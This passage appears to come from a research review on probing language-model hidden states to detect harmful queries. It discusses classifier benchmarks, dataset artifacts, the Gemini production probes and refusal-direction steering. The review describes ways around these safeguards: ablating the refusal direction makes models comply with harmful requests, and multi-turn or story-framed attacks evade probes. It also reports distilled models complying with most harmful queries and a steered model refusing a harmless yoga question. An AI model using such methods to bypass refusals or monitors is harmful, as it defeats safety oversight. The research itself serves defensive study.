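Llorente-Saguer ran existing safety classifiers on the same queries, and two of them did better than the probes. At 1% FPR, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) caught 93.2% of harmful queries and WildGuard (7 billion) caught 99.6%. ShieldGemma (9 billion) caught only 30.4%, despite an AUC of 0.939.

The mixture of harmless queries explains the discrepancy. Averaged over the harmful queries, ShieldGemma's AUC is about 0.994 against Alpaca and 0.830 against XSTest's hard negatives. Alpaca supplies two-thirds of the harmless queries and so two-thirds of the pairs:

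AUC = (500 × 0.994 + 250 × 0.830) / 750 = 0.939

The easy pairs thus keep the AUC high. At 1% FPR, however, only about 7 of the 750 harmless queries can be flagged. ShieldGemma gives many XSTest queries high scores, so the threshold has to be above nearly all of them, and most harmful queries then fall below it. At this FPR, ShieldGemma catches 80% to 95% of harmful queries, depending on their dataset, when the harmless queries come only from Alpaca, but 15% to 31% when they come only from XSTest.

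The probes don't have this weakness on XSTest, but the difference in form between XSTest's questions and the harmful datasets' instructions may have helped them, as in the experiment by In and colleagues. The probes' average AUC for HarmBench queries is 0.979 against XSTest and 0.961 against Alpaca, so XSTest's harmless queries, which were supposed to be hard negatives, were easier to separate than Alpaca's. XSTest also contains 200 harmful queries written as counterparts to its harmless ones, with the same alarming words. When Tsatsos trained and tested probes on these matched queries, the AUCs for four base models were only 0.88 to 0.93.

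### Why two ways of pooling give different directions

Llorente-Saguer compared two directions in the four instruction-tuned models. One was fitted to the largest value of each hidden-state coordinate across the query's tokens, and the other to the hidden state at the last token of the chat template. Each direction separates harmful from harmless queries almost perfectly on the type of vector it was fitted to, with mean AUCs of 0.990 and 0.991 respectively. At the same layer, the two directions are 73° apart on average, while unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would be nearly 90° apart. The two fitting rules also differ slightly, but applying both to the same type of vector gives directions only about 9° apart.

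The likely reason is that the two methods summarise different hidden states. Taking the largest value of each coordinate combines values from different tokens into a vector that does not occur at any one position, and much of it depends on individual words in the query. The last token of the template comes after the query and just before the reply, so its hidden state can also contain preparation for the reply, such as a tendency to refuse. Researchers use the same last-token construction to find the refusal direction. Harmful and harmless queries differ in both summaries, but along different coordinates.

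Llorente-Saguer checked this by removing the last-token direction w from every vector x (x′ = x − (w · x)w) and fitting a new direction to what remained. The AUC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 at the last token and changed by at most 0.02 for the pooled vectors. The paper leaves open whether the two directions are two views of one feature or reflect two separate features. Either way, a high AUC doesn't identify the direction the model uses, if it uses one.

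In the same four models, harmful queries were easiest to detect at the last token of the template, where the mean TPR at 1% FPR was 0.908, compared with 0.813 for the pooled vectors and 0.693 for the last token of the query without a template. The signal at that position could still influence the first word of the reply, but detecting it there does not show that it does.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 categories of harm, from employment scams to weapons, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At all layers but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variance among the 55 sets of weights. This suggests a common harmfulness direction, but the harmless examples for all 55 probes came from Alpaca, which would also make the weights more alike. The probes' mean accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data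 from the training collections and at best 0.65 on other datasets.

Shah and colleagues also deleted each probe's direction and found that newly trained probes still had high accuracy. When Llorente-Saguer deleted the mean difference from pooled vectors, the AUC of a new direction fell to 0.598 on average. These results are compatible because deleting the mean difference makes the two class averages coincide, which leaves a new probe little information to separate the classes. A trained probe's direction usually differs somewhat from the mean difference, so deleting it leaves the averages apart.

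### From base models to distilled reasoning models

The evidence on reasoning models comes mainly from Tsatsos, who trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to the R1 distillation of that base and to the base developer's instruction-tuned chat model. Because both models started from the same weights, comparing them involves fewer confounding differences than comparing unrelated reasoning and instruction-tuned models. All four distillations complied with over 70% of harmful queries in the experiment by In and colleagues.

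Tsatsos divided XSTest's 450 queries into eight groups, keeping each kind of harmless query with its harmful counterpart. In each of eight rounds, Tsatsos trained the probe on seven groups and used it to score the remaining one. The table gives the mean AUCs and the angle between the mean-difference directions of the base and distilled models.

| Base model | Base probe on base | Base probe on distilled | Distilled model's own probe | Chat model's own probe | Angle, base to distilled |
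|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.899 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.948 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.951 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 30.5° |

The base probes work about as well on the distilled models as on the base models, although distillation rotated the direction by 30° or more. A 30° rotation should lower the AUC only slightly. If each class's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, the AUC corresponds to a separation of d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an AUC of 0.90, d′ is 1.81. In the simplest model, a 30° rotation multiplies d′ by cos 30°, or 0.87, which gives 1.57 and an AUC of 0.87. The transferred probes did better than this, retaining 88% to 98% of the separation achieved by the distilled models' own probes.

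Training on R1's text therefore did not erase the harm signal that the base models had. On XSTest, the distilled models' own probes did slightly worse than the chat models' in three of four families. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, where the gap was larger for the 14-billion-parameter model. The distilled model's probe scored 0.724 there, and the chat model's scored 0.815. Instruction tuning may thus make harmful queries somewhat easier to distinguish from alarming but harmless ones. But this difference is far too small to explain why the two kinds of model differ so much in compliance.

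Setting a threshold was harder than transferring the probes' ranking of queries. On OR-Bench, the base probes at their default threshold flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful queries and 29% to 42% of the hard negatives, compared with at most 3% of Alpaca's ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the hard negatives. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful queries caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. The probes outperformed classifiers that used only the query's words, by margins that varied across datasets.

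Tsatsos tested four model families and one distillation recipe, too few to establish that probes always still work after further training. In Llorente-Saguer's Gemma-3 models, instruction tuning rotated the harmfulness direction by 73°. At a 1% false positive rate, the base model's direction detected only 17.5% of harmful queries in the instruction-tuned model, compared with 75.1% for that model's own direction. Tsatsos also used plain text without a chat template and did not measure the models' responses. The results describe hidden states at the end of a query, before a reasoning model starts its chain of thought.

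### What probes show about model size

Model size makes little difference to detection in the sizes tested. Llorente-Saguer extended the experiment to larger versions of Qwen3.5. The mean difference in the instruction-tuned models had an AUC of 0.987 at 0.8 billion parameters, 0.993 at 2 billion, 0.994 at 4 billion and 0.995 at 9 billion. TPR at 1% FPR was 0.821, 0.870, 0.907 and 0.893, respectively. AUCs this close to 1 leave little room for improvement, so larger models could have an advantage on harder queries that this test doesn't show.

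The matched XSTest queries leave more room for scores to differ, and the 32-billion-parameter distillation did best on them and the 7-billion one worst. These models differ in more than size, because the smallest descends from a model specialised in mathematics. Larger models also have longer hidden-state vectors, with 5,120 coordinates in the 32-billion model and 3,584 in the 7-billion one, which gives a probe more parameters to fit.

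The larger R1 distillations complied with more of StrongREJECT's harmful queries in the experiment by In and colleagues, but the probes that Tsatsos trained on the larger distillations mostly had higher AUCs. Four models and two different sets of queries are too few to establish a relationship, but these results don't suggest that the larger models comply more because their hidden states contain less information about harm.

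Evidence is sparser for models above 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos had to load the 32-billion-parameter models at reduced numerical precision to fit them in memory, and most other probing studies use models of 9 billion parameters or fewer. Training a probe requires access to a model's hidden states, so only the developers of commercial models can probe them. The results are also weak evidence about the original R1, which is about 20 times as large as the largest distillation Tsatsos probed and went through safety training that the distillations did not.

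### Probes as working detectors

An operator who wants to block harmful queries can use a probe whatever the model would have replied. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built a detector of this kind called SIREN. It averages the hidden states over all tokens at every layer and fits a probe to each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero. It keeps the coordinates with the largest weights and multiplies them by a layer weight:

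layer weight = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

Here f is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest F1 across all layers. A small neural network then classifies the combined vector. On a 4-billion-parameter model, SIREN trains 14 million parameters and leaves the model unchanged.

In work presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026, Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models built from the same underlying models. Across seven benchmarks of queries and responses, SIREN's average F1 ranged from 85.6 to 86.7 for models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, while the guard models' ranged from 70.7 to 83.4. SIREN was trained on data from those benchmarks, so part of its lead may come from having learned how each one labels harm. It also did better on a benchmark of reasoning traces that it wasn't trained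 on, by an average of 11.2% F1 for the 8-billion-parameter models. The comparison used complete queries and responses from standard benchmarks and didn't test resistance to jailbreaks. F1 also doesn't show how many harmful queries SIREN would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, its commercial model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and covered only requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was long input. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks inside prompts of up to about a million tokens. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 90-token request contributes only one ten-thousandth of the average.

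Using the highest single-token score avoids this dilution, but it gives a long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. One probe that used this method flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of long harmless ones, although its training data contained no long prompts. It also flagged 6.7% of short harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks.

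The probe's overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only for the 8% of queries where the probe was least certain reduced the error below that of either method alone, though the error bars are wide. The probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They monitored only what users sent, not Gemini's responses, and recommend training probes on outputs next.

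## Whether probes read harm or wording

A probe can separate harmful from harmless queries without using any information about harm. Researchers usually take the two kinds of query from different datasets, and each dataset has its own vocabulary, subjects and sentence forms. A probe that learned only to tell the datasets apart would still have a high AUC.

A language model's activations make it easy to tell which dataset a text came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 texts from 18 datasets of ordinary requests, harmful requests and attacks on AI systems, and trained a classifier to identify each text's dataset from the activations. It was right for 89% of the texts, and for 96.6% when it used a re-encoded version of the activations. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 each contained only harmful texts or only harmless ones, so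 identifying one of those datasets was enough to tell whether a text was labeled harmful.

### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes learn wording rather than harm. They trained probes on the last token's final-layer hidden state in seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test queries came from the same two datasets, one harmful and one harmless.

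They then trained probes on Alpaca's harmless instructions and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets that the probes had not seen. Two of the 14 results show the range:

| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
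| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Probes did not generalise reliably better on larger models. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval had an accuracy on AdvBench of 12.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 43.4% for the 14-billion one and 36.2% for the 72-billion one. In the Llama family, accuracy was 16.7% for the 70-billion-parameter model, lower than for the 8-billion one.

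### How accuracy can collapse while the ranking survives

Each of the three new datasets contains either only harmful or only harmless queries. Accuracy on AdvBench is therefore the share of its queries that score above the probe's threshold, and it doesn't show how they rank against harmless queries. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, Dolly's queries score between 0.05 and 0.20, and AdvBench's score between 0.30 and 0.45. The probe's accuracy is 100% on Dolly and 0% on AdvBench, yet every harmful query scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. Wang and colleagues give only accuracies, so readers can't tell whether the probe no longer separates harmful queries from harmless ones or still separates them but gives them all lower scores.

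Their training and test sets also differ in form. ForbiddenQuestions and most of BeaverTailsEval consist of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. Whether a query was a question or an instruction was therefore a good predictor of harm during training. In testing, however, AdvBench's harmful instructions had the same form as Alpaca's harmless ones. If this explains much of the collapse, it confirms that probes pick up sentence form when form predicts harm in the training data, but a probe trained on more varied data might do much better.

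Fomin tested this with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, in which each dataset in turn serves as the test set and the probe trains on all the others. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets. Across four models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. These losses are much smaller than the falls in accuracy in the table above, but they are serious. For the Llama model, the share of pairs in which the probe ranks a harmless text above a harmful one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not fully recover the lost AUC.

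In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used the same procedure, but added an instruction after the user's turn to classify the input, and trained the probe on the hidden state at the end of that instruction. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, this raised the AUC by about 3 points out of 100, but accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 by only 1.8 to 2.8 points. The probe ranked inputs about as well when the instruction used the labels "A" and "B", with no stated meaning, as when it used "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement did not depend on alarming words in the instruction. David and Fomin still do not claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself, because of the findings of Wang and colleagues.

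### Word counts and harmless rewrites

Wang and colleagues compared their probes with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that here used only counts of words and short word sequences. On familiar datasets, naive Bayes was 84% to 100% accurate, with most results above 95%. Since word counts alone can produce such high accuracy, a probe's high accuracy on these datasets cannot show that it detects anything beyond wording. It also doesn't show that the probe relies on the same words, since two classifiers can reach the same answers using different features.

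In the next experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each query with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 99.5% accurate on the original data, but it wrongly flagged 79.4% of the rewritten AdvBench queries as harmful. Across three models and four harmful datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten queries.

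The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless rewrites. Accuracy for the Llama probe recovered from 20.6% to 96.0%, and in the other cases to between 82.7% and 100%, so the phrasing of the rewrites had caused most of the false alarms. However, the researchers paraphrased only harmless queries, and a probe that classifies any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would show the same recovery. Ruling this out would require paraphrasing the harmful queries too and checking that the probe still flags them.

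Some of the rewrites may also be poor examples of harmless queries. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacement words that sound or look like the originals, and its prompt included the change from "launder money" to "lauder clothes" as an example. Odd phrases like this are close in spelling to the harmful originals and unlike anything in Alpaca.

Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's 250 harmless queries, but in Schwarz's *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes for five models flagged at most 1.2% of them. Schwarz trained the probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, which both consist mainly of instructions, while XSTest's queries are mostly short questions. A probe trained on harmful questions would be more likely to flag XSTest's queries. How often a probe wrongly flags these queries thus seems to depend on its training data as well as on the queries' alarming words.

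Models may recognise harm even when probes perform poorly. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether queries were harmful, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench queries and nearly all of the Alpaca and Dolly ones. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that probes fail to use that understanding. However, they tested this only on the original datasets, so the results don't establish that the models would have distinguished a query about making a bomb from a similarly worded one about making bread.

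### Removing the telling words

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a more extreme result. It tested probes for several language models on text without the words that best predicted the label, and the AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

An AUC below 0.10 means that the harmful query scores lower than the harmless one in more than 90% of pairs. A probe that had lost the signal would have an AUC of about 0.5, whereas changing the sign of every score here would give an AUC above 0.90. The hidden states of the edited harmful and harmless queries must therefore still differ systematically, but in the opposite direction from the one the probe learned.

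For example, a probe might add 3 points for an alarming word and subtract 1 point for computer vocabulary, because many of the harmless training queries were about programming. Harmful queries about hacking would then score 3 − 1 = 2, and harmless queries about cooking would score 0. Without the alarming words, the hacking queries would score −1, below all the cooking queries, so the AUC would fall from 1 to 0. Whether something similar happened in the actual experiment is uncertain.

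The result is strong evidence that these probes depended on a few words, but weaker evidence about whether they detect harm, because deleting those words can also remove the harm. Without the word "bomb", a query about making a bomb may no longer be harmful, and a human reader might not recognize it as harmful either. The paper's second test avoids this problem by using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes also had weaknesses on these pairs, and in a small pilot, training on such pairs made probes substantially more robust.

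### High scores from an untrained network

A model with random parameters has learned nothing about harm, so a probe that works on one must be using something else. Maruyama and Pace tested this on Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout training. At each of 39 snapshots, they computed mean-difference directions between Alpaca's queries and harmful queries in seven categories, such as violence, fraud and violations of privacy. Their AUC on held-out queries from the same sources was already very high near the start of training.

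A probe can pick up on wording even in an untrained network, because the network assigns each token its own random vector and traces of that vector persist through the layers. Queries that contain "steal" will therefore produce different hidden states from queries that do not. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test queries in different vocabulary, the AUC at early snapshots fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories. It stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy, so the rewriting had not removed every cue.

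They also used the rewritten datasets from Wang and colleagues. When the probe had to separate harmful queries from harmless rewrites with the same grammar, the AUC was near chance for the untrained network and mostly rose during training. This suggests that the later models' hidden states contain something about a query's content that the untrained network lacks. With the paraphrased rewrites, which differ from the harmful queries in form, the AUC was again high early in training. Paraphrasing removed the false alarms in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but here it created a new difference for the probe to detect.

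### Hard negatives in other languages

Translation gives another way to compare easy and hard tests. Aziz and colleagues found that probes trained in high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless queries almost as well in languages with little training data, even though the models' refusal rate fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. This would be a clear case of models recognizing harm without refusing, but Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, objected that the harmless queries in that work were too easy to distinguish from the harmful ones.

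They trained probes on English queries and applied them to machine translations into nine languages. The easy test used AdvBench and Alpaca, and the hard one used XSTest's harmful and harmless queries. A rule based only on a query's length had an AUC of 0.688 on the easy test but only 0.534 on the hard one. These are some of the probes' AUCs for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
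|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results. On the easy test, the signal appears to persist after translation into every language, but on the hard test it almost disappears in Amharic. Weaker recognition of harmful queries could therefore partly explain a lower refusal rate in such languages.

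Poor translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Balani and Panda translated the queries back into English and found that the Telugu and Vietnamese versions kept about the same amount of the original wording, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The models also split words in some languages into many more tokens, which accounted for about half of the remaining difference between languages. Nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

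The near-perfect scores on the hard test are probably too high. The probes tested on other languages were trained on all 450 English queries, so every test query was a translation of a training query. With 3,584 weights and 450 examples, a probe can fit individual queries and then label their French translations by their similarity to the originals. The English score has a related problem, because ordinary cross-validation can put closely related XSTest queries in both the training and the test data. Tsatsos, who held out whole groups of related queries, measured AUCs of only 0.88 to 0.93 on the same dataset with other models. The drop for Amharic still shows that the Amharic hidden states don't resemble the English ones enough for the probe to work.

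### How much probes add to the text

If probes relied only on wording, a classifier trained on the words alone should do as well on the same test. Tsatsos made this comparison for four base models. XSTest suits the comparison because it matches harmful queries with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?".

| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench |
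|---|---|---|
| Probes on hidden states | 0.878 to 0.931 | 0.669 to 0.840 |
| Best text-only classifier (short character sequences) | 0.728 | 0.640 |

On XSTest, a classifier based on single words had an AUC of 0.679 and one based on length had 0.508. The probes did better than the best text-only classifier for every model and in every held-out group of queries, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. Hidden states therefore contain information about harmfulness that these classifiers could not get from the text. Part of this information may be general knowledge of language. For example, a language model already represents that "process" refers to software, which a classifier cannot learn from 450 queries.

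On OR-Bench, the probes' margin over the text-only classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for the Llama model the two confidence intervals overlapped. The choice of harmless queries again made a large difference. When Tsatsos paired the same harmful queries with Alpaca's instructions instead, every probe had an AUC between 0.944 and 0.998.

Schwarz built a stricter test from pairs of queries with the same topic and similar framing, where one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them all by hand. The main set has 70 pairs. Mean-difference probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a conventional test with AdvBench and XSTest, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. Two text-only classifiers trained on the same data had AUCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the conventional test, but 0.535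 and 0.567 on the pairs. Wording alone was therefore nearly enough for the conventional test but little better than chance on the pairs, where the probes retained a moderate signal.

Schwarz's probes scored the harmful query above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but scores overlapped across topics, evidently because they depended a good deal on how risky the topic was. Suppose a harmful query about malware scores 5 and its harmless partner 4, while a harmful query about fraud scores 3 and its partner 2. Any threshold low enough to catch both harmful queries also flags the harmless one about malware. With thresholds carried over from the training datasets, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful queries but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

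The hidden states contained more information than these probes extracted. For three of the models, Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the matched pairs, and they had AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the remaining pairs. However, a word-based classifier trained the same way reached 0.955, so the pairs had their own patterns of wording. Training on matched pairs made the harmful action easier to detect but did not fully separate it from the language describing it.

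### Controls for a detection study

These results suggest six controls for a study meant to measure whether models detect harm. The last column of the table applies them to the experiment by In and colleagues, who asked models for verdicts on 50 harmful and 50 harmless queries from different datasets.

| Control | What it guards against | In the experiment with 50 queries of each kind |
|---|---|---|
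| A harmless counterpart for each harmful query, with the same topic and sentence form | Detecting the topic or the form | Absent |
| A text-only classifier on the same queries | Crediting the model with what the words alone reveal | Absent |
| Test data from datasets or query types that the probe did not train on | Learning a dataset's style | Not needed, since there is no probe to train |
| Rewrites that change the harm and keep the wording, and rewrites that do the reverse | Relying on particular phrases | Absent |
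| Error rates at a threshold chosen in advance, as well as AUC | Good ranking with unusable decisions, or the reverse | AUC only |
| The same probe on an untrained network | Reading the identity of tokens | Not applicable to a stated verdict |

The experiment avoids the most common fault of probing studies because the models gave their verdicts without training on labelled queries from either source. The difference in sentence form between the two sources could still have raised the AUC considerably. If 70% of the harmful queries and 10% of the harmless ones were instructions, a rule that scored every instruction above every question would rank 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of harmful-harmless pairs correctly and tie on another 34%. With each tie counted as half, its AUC would be 0.80, even though the rule ignores harm. These percentages are invented, but In and colleagues could measure the real ones from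 their 100 queries. They could also repeat the test with XSTest's own harmful queries.

How accurately models detect harm in well-matched queries matters for the claim that reasoning models recognise harm and ignore it. Suppose that harm scores follow bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless queries, and that a model refuses every query scoring above a threshold. If the threshold is set so that the model refuses 1% of harmless queries, close to the over-refusal rate of the R1 distillations, it would comply with 28% of harmful queries at an AUC of 0.98 and 70% at an AUC of 0.90. The R1 distillations complied with about 70% on JailbreakBench. If the AUC on well-matched queries is nearer 0.90, those models could be acting on an imprecise signal with a high threshold for refusal. The true AUC for JailbreakBench may well be higher because its queries are mostly blatant, but an AUC from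 mismatched datasets can't establish that.

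## Experiments that separate harmfulness from refusal

Researchers also change the hidden state and see whether the response changes, because a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Their experiments suggest that some models have two partly separate signals, one for how harmful a query is and one for whether to refuse it. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and the results vary between model families.

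### Why researchers change the hidden state

Harm can be easy to detect in the hidden states even when the response depends on something else. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946. For some prompts, however, the outcome changed depending on whether the model ran or skipped a particular layer.

A layer can clearly separate harmful from harmless prompts without having much influence on the response. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaced part of the hidden state of 32 harmful prompts with the corresponding average for harmless ones. With the replacement at the layers where the two kinds of prompt were easiest to tell apart, a Gemma model complied with only 22% of the harmful prompts and a Llama model with 16%. The replacement caused more compliance at other layers.

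The most common intervention is steering, which adds a direction to the hidden state. For a hidden state x, a direction v of length 1 and a chosen strength α:

steered state = x + αv

The opposite test, called ablation, subtracts (x · v)v, which is the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmfulness direction was (0.6, 0.8), and a query with vector (2, 1) had a harm score of 2. Adding 3 times the direction gives (3.8, 3.4), which scores 5. Ablating the direction gives (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. If adding the direction makes the model refuse a harmless query, or ablating it makes the model fulfil a harmful one, the direction can affect the response. A good experiment repeats the test with random directions of the same length, because any large change to a hidden state may disrupt a model.

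### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, at each layer and at each template token after the instruction. They then chose the resulting direction that best controlled refusal. Ablating this direction throughout a model made the model fulfil harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

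This work left unclear what the refusal direction represents. The models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and almost none of the harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations for the two sets could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both. A harm signal can still be read from models edited to remove the refusal direction, which suggests that harmfulness and refusal are not the same.

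### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where a model mistakenly fulfils a harmful query or refuses a harmless one. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2, with 7 billion parameters each, and Llama 3, with 8 billion.

Removing the template tokens that follow the instruction made the models refuse less often. On AdvBench, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. The last token of the instruction can attend to the whole query, so the models may need the template tokens to turn information about the query into a refusal.

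The researchers then computed two cluster centres at each layer, the average hidden state of refused harmful queries and that of accepted harmless ones. They checked which centre the mistakes were closer to. On average, the answer depended on the token:

| Type of query | Closer centre at the last token of the instruction | Closer centre at the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
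| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The queries therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's response at the end of the template, although in Llama 2 the grouping by response appears only in the later layers.

To score individual queries, Zhao and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. With h for the query's hidden state at the last token of the instruction, the harm score is:

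harm score = average over all layers of [cos(h, harmful centre) − cos(h, harmless centre)]

If the two similarities are 0.8 and 0.5 at one layer and 0.6 and 0.5 at another, the differences are 0.3 and 0.1, and the score over these two layers is their average, 0.2. A positive score means the query is closer to the harmful centre. The refusal score uses the same formula at the last token of the template, with centres for refused and accepted queries. Both scores measure only similarity to two averages, although the paper calls them the model's "beliefs".

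The harmless queries that Llama 2 refused had negative harm scores. Many of the harmful queries it accepted had positive scores, so the model complied even though the harm signal was present. Others had negative scores, so the model may not have recognised the harm in them.

Shared style may partly explain this pattern, because the refused harmless queries and some of the accepted ones used for the harmless centre came from XSTest. But style alone doesn't explain the whole table well, because the same kinds of query were closer to the opposite centre a few tokens later.

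### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2 the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. Steering Llama 3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

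This result alone doesn't establish that the harmfulness direction represents harm, because many different directions can make a model refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless queries together.

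The reply-inversion task gets around this problem by making "harmful" and "refuse" call for different words. Zhao and colleagues put a question after each instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a question about how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No". If a direction makes the query seem more harmful to the model, adding it should change the answer to "Certainly". If it only makes refusal-like words more likely, adding it should favour "No". These were the results for Qwen2:

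| Query | Change to the hidden states | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract the refusal direction | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Shifts towards "No" |
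| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

Both directions make the model refuse an ordinary request, but they have opposite effects on its answer to the added question. If they were stronger and weaker versions of a single signal, they would change the model's response in the same way in both situations.

Subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless query shifted the answer from "No" towards "Certainly", as expected if the direction favours negative replies. This is the most telling result, because if the direction represented harm, subtracting it would make the query seem even less harmful and the answer would remain "No". Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No", but this is weaker evidence because the answer was already "No".

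However, the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, while they added the refusal direction to all input tokens because it had almost no effect when added to the instruction alone. This difference could partly explain the contrast. A further test on Qwen2 and Llama 3 reduces this concern. The researchers computed the difference between harmful and harmless queries at several token positions, and added each resulting direction to the tokens before the question. The direction from the last token of the instruction changed answers to "Certainly" most often.

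The models also sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original instruction, so the researchers adapted the question's wording to each model. Answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it, so the experiment is good evidence that the refusal direction favours negative words, but weaker evidence that it represents a decision to withhold help.

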